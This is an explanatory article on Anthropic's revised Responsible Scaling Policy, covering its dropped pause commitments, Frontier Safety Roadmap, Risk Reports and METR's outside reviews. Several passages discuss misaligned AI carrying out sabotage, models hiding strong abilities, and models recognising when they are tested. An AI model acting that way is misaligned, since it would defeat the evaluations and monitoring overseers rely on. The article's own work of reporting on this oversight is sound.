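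Karnofsky conceded that waiting would not "obviously" have been wrong. But staff would have had to work from two conflicting plans, the old requirements and a new list of achievable goals. He also thought that using the clause would alarm hardly anyone, and that other companies would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought a reasoned revision in advance would send a better message, and that the last possible moment might come fairly soon anyway.

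But rivals could learn the same lesson from the revision. The old clause also applied only if another developer was already creating the danger, a condition the new policy lacks. As Mowshowitz reads version 3, Anthropic may now cross a threshold first. It must still explain such a decision in a Risk Report, including how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. That preserves some of the openness METR wanted in 2023, but Anthropic has more freedom to go ahead.

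### Does the change weaken the case for regulation?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the more ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky thought regulators might dismiss these as empty talk, since companies do not plan to follow them on their own, or might conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He thought both views were mostly true, and did not want to keep a flawed policy just to hide that.

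This is honest, but it fits poorly with another part of his argument. Karnofsky had observed that governments can much more easily require what AI companies already do. Mowshowitz pointed out that this counts against giving up commitments. If no company says it will pause, a law requiring pauses looks more radical. Karnofsky's best answer is that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so lawmakers never had a real example to copy.

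He also wrote that governments had not come close to requiring pauses under certain conditions. One commenter disagreed, citing the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They do much of the judging themselves, under their own safety policies, so how strict the code is depends on what those policies say.

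### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some of the harshest critics agreed that the old commitment had to be dropped. Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the policy "obviously unworkable" but thought Anthropic should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. Karnofsky wanted people to judge the changes on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He was frustrated that some treated the RSP as a "sacred cow", and said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known they would. Mowshowitz replied that the commitments had got their force from the prospect of public anger. The reply is strong because Karnofsky's own idea of a forcing function depends on companies fearing embarrassment.

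The policy texts mostly support the critics. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The promise was never absolute, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and version 2 had its escape clause. But a reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to pause unless the stated exception applied.

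Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the change. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that many staff could see early discussion of a replacement as early as January 2025. A company has to be able to discuss a change before deciding on it, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved this one only shortly before the announcement. Even so, it is awkward that Anthropic was still describing the commitment in strong terms while some of its staff were working to remove it.

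Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company in advance. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. According to aysja, people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Thomas conceded that many employees had shown poor judgement in presenting it as much more binding than it turned out to be, and that this had played some part in recruiting people concerned about safety.

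The best-documented case is an old exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and suggested the critic had not read the policy. In 2026, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the text required, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. He added that he had always thought RSPs depended on becoming regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

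Thomas thought the exchange was a poor example of staff overselling the policy. Hubinger was describing the text, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and Hubinger answered that it "commits to pausing". Most readers would take that as an assurance about the company's behaviour.

Karnofsky guessed that there was "at least some truth" in the complaints, but was surprised by how few details he saw of who had promised what, and who had relied on it. He could not recall encountering such promises himself, but this is limited evidence, since he joined full time only in 2025 and the disputed statements mostly date from 2023 and 2024. He had already written in the post that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

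Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments on the subject had seemed clear and consistent over the years. Another commenter disagreed and cited the 2024 Carnegie paper's promise to delay AI if needed. Karnofsky replied that his writing on if-then commitments had always relied on government action to reduce risk, and had generally discussed escape clauses too.

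## What did the new policy put in place, and has it worked?

The old policy was meant to set out what would keep the risk from AI low, get Anthropic's staff to build safeguards in time, and give the public some idea of how dangerous the models were. The rewrite Karnofsky led split these jobs among recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. By early December 2026, Anthropic had met most of the Roadmap goals that had come due and had published two Risk Reports. METR found part of the first report inadequate and questioned one conclusion in the second.

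### Recommendations for the whole industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It says developers should make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, ideally to an outside body with the power to reject it. Anthropic no longer tries to specify future safeguards in detail.

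| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What all leading developers should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threats | The same for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-backed hackers |
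| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up | Improve security, monitoring, alignment assessments and jailbreak testing, with outside review | Neither states, the company's own staff nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

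Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and misaligned AI. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research, where the safeguards would be much harder to build.

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were less careful. It now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because it promises a good argument and judges for itself whether the argument is good.

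The thresholds have also changed. The threshold for new weapons had covered only damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Version 3.3, in May, extended it to comparable damage, but the model must now be able to stand in for a rare expert, where before it only had to help significantly. There is no threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this odd and thought Anthropic would have to deal with them in practice.

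Three further commitments depend on what competitors do. A model counts as "highly capable" once it has crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own are as good. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to copy it but need not delay anything.

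GovAI welcomed the promise to copy better safeguards. The commitments to delay will rarely apply, because the duty to match the others ends if even one competitor is careless, and a clear lead is unlikely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

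Anthropic must maintain a public list of safety goals, share the full version with all full-time employees, and report whether it meets the goals. It may change them, but says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it. If it misses a goal, it must discuss this in a Risk Report, but the policy sets no other penalty.

Karnofsky wanted the goals to be ambitious but, unlike the old security requirements, achievable. He also wanted them to be useful under a wide range of assumptions, because a public deadline can occupy many departments with work that turns out not to help.

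Anthropic logs changes to the Roadmap by date, and its *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals the company has finished, changed or dropped. The following record is drawn from both, as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met, but Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
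| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared it met on 8 July |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly met after the delay |
| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check that training and behaviour fit Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
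| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | In progress |
| Automate the investigation of cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | In progress |
| Make broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress |

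The clearest success was in finding jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outsiders who can get past its classifiers, and wanted an in-house method that worked at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and tried it on eight questions from its biological weapons bounties, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In February Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could meet this goal, which seems to have been ambitious. But Anthropic graded the result itself and had not yet published a detailed account.

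The security work shows how much freedom the company has to change its priorities. In May, ten days before the deadline for planning a secure research environment, it postponed the work to put more people on basic security improvements. It also doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little on the physical security the project was meant to include.

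The alignment goal went worst. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the public document describing how the model should behave. It had also planned to test its safety arguments thoroughly, probably by seeing whether its methods could catch models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company reasonably stopped running it routinely. It did less of the testing than it had planned. It then retired the whole goal while it considered what would work better, so there is no longer a public deadline for finishing the tests.

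### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also describe each model's abilities and safeguards, state where the company's practices have departed from the previous report, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

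A finding of high risk does not require Anthropic to stop. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to stop. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors, must also approve the report. GovAI thought admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report would cause much less alarm than a pause would.

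The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days, including whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, but the rules do not exclude people for having worked with its staff, as METR did with Karnofsky.

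Karnofsky was cautious because he considered this kind of review high-stakes and untried. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers by committing to work with them, and warned that the company would otherwise be "grading its own homework". GovAI still came to view the rewrite more favourably than it had at first. It especially valued the reporting on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

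Anthropic has since tightened some of the rules and loosened others. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request an outside review and gave it power over the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose that it has made redactions, but lets it limit the complete report to 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. The limit matters because the policy relies partly on employees to object if the public version hides too much.

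### What METR found

METR began reviewing Anthropic's work before the policy required it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report that Anthropic had written under the old policy about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. METR assessed both the original report and a revised version.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the case on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report inadequate. Anthropic had shared non-public material with METR for the review. METR updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but kept its verdict.

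The second report, published in August, covered February to July. According to a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and raised the risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons because it had discovered the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The policy is doing at least part of what Karnofsky wanted, since it made Anthropic publish worse ratings for itself.

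Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests had missed. If the models were misaligned in this way, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. So the conclusion depends heavily on the tests. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also noted that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review, and thought it should request one next time.

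Anthropic also lists ways its argument about misalignment could fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or their abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as the models grow larger. Some misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. Models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would be especially damaging because the argument depends heavily on tests.

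On 5 November METR published two more assessments. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it had a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said otherwise in August, writing that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

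For the other assessment, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic was advancing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and that METR thought much of the increase came from AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

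### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has struggled to define this threshold. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities grow, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

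Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and further acceleration is likely. The threshold does not apply if AI does a great deal of the research but only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that the overall pace still looks normal. Anthropic narrowed the threshold while approaching it, which invites suspicion, but the change did not delay the finding for long.

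On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The previous version had said only that it might do so imminently. The company explained that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Crossing the threshold calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, which include ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and Risk Reports with outside review. It does not require Anthropic to pause or to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic had thought it could plausibly reach this point as soon as early 2027, and had expected to finish most of the Roadmap first. It crossed the threshold before then. The new monitoring was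 not due until January, and Anthropic had retired the Roadmap's only alignment goal three weeks before the crossing.

It is less clear whether outside review is now compulsory. That rule, like the two commitments to delay work because of competitors, applies when a particular model has crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain but did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. Zinner thinks that statement and the filing can both be true, since the statement is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. If so, Anthropic can cross its most important threshold before the rules that depend on it take effect. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how the company interprets those rules.

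### Amodei's case for slowing down

Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic was voluntarily delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Lotz, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

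Version 3 allows the delay but does not seem to require it. Anthropic had added wording in April clarifying that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have minded, though other news may have moved the price.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defended the broader strategy on much the same grounds as Karnofsky. He considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also argued that a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices. He said that when people turned down other employers because of a responsible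 practice at Anthropic, he asked them to tell those employers why, and the companies soon became much more interested in adopting it. This is plausible, but it is the chief executive's own account, and he named no company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

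### Have other companies followed?

When GovAI assessed version 3, eleven other companies had broadly similar safety policies, but none explained its decisions to go ahead with a model in the structured way that Risk Reports require. GovAI hoped these companies would adopt both the reports and the Roadmap, but worried that they would copy only the weaker commitments.

AI companies have taken some steps towards outside assessment. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside their companies. METR wrote the report, so it does not commit any of the companies to publishing their own. Laws may do more to get other companies to publish risk reports. GovAI found that much of the content of Anthropic's Risk Reports resembles what companies must already provide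 under California's SB-53 and the European code of practice.
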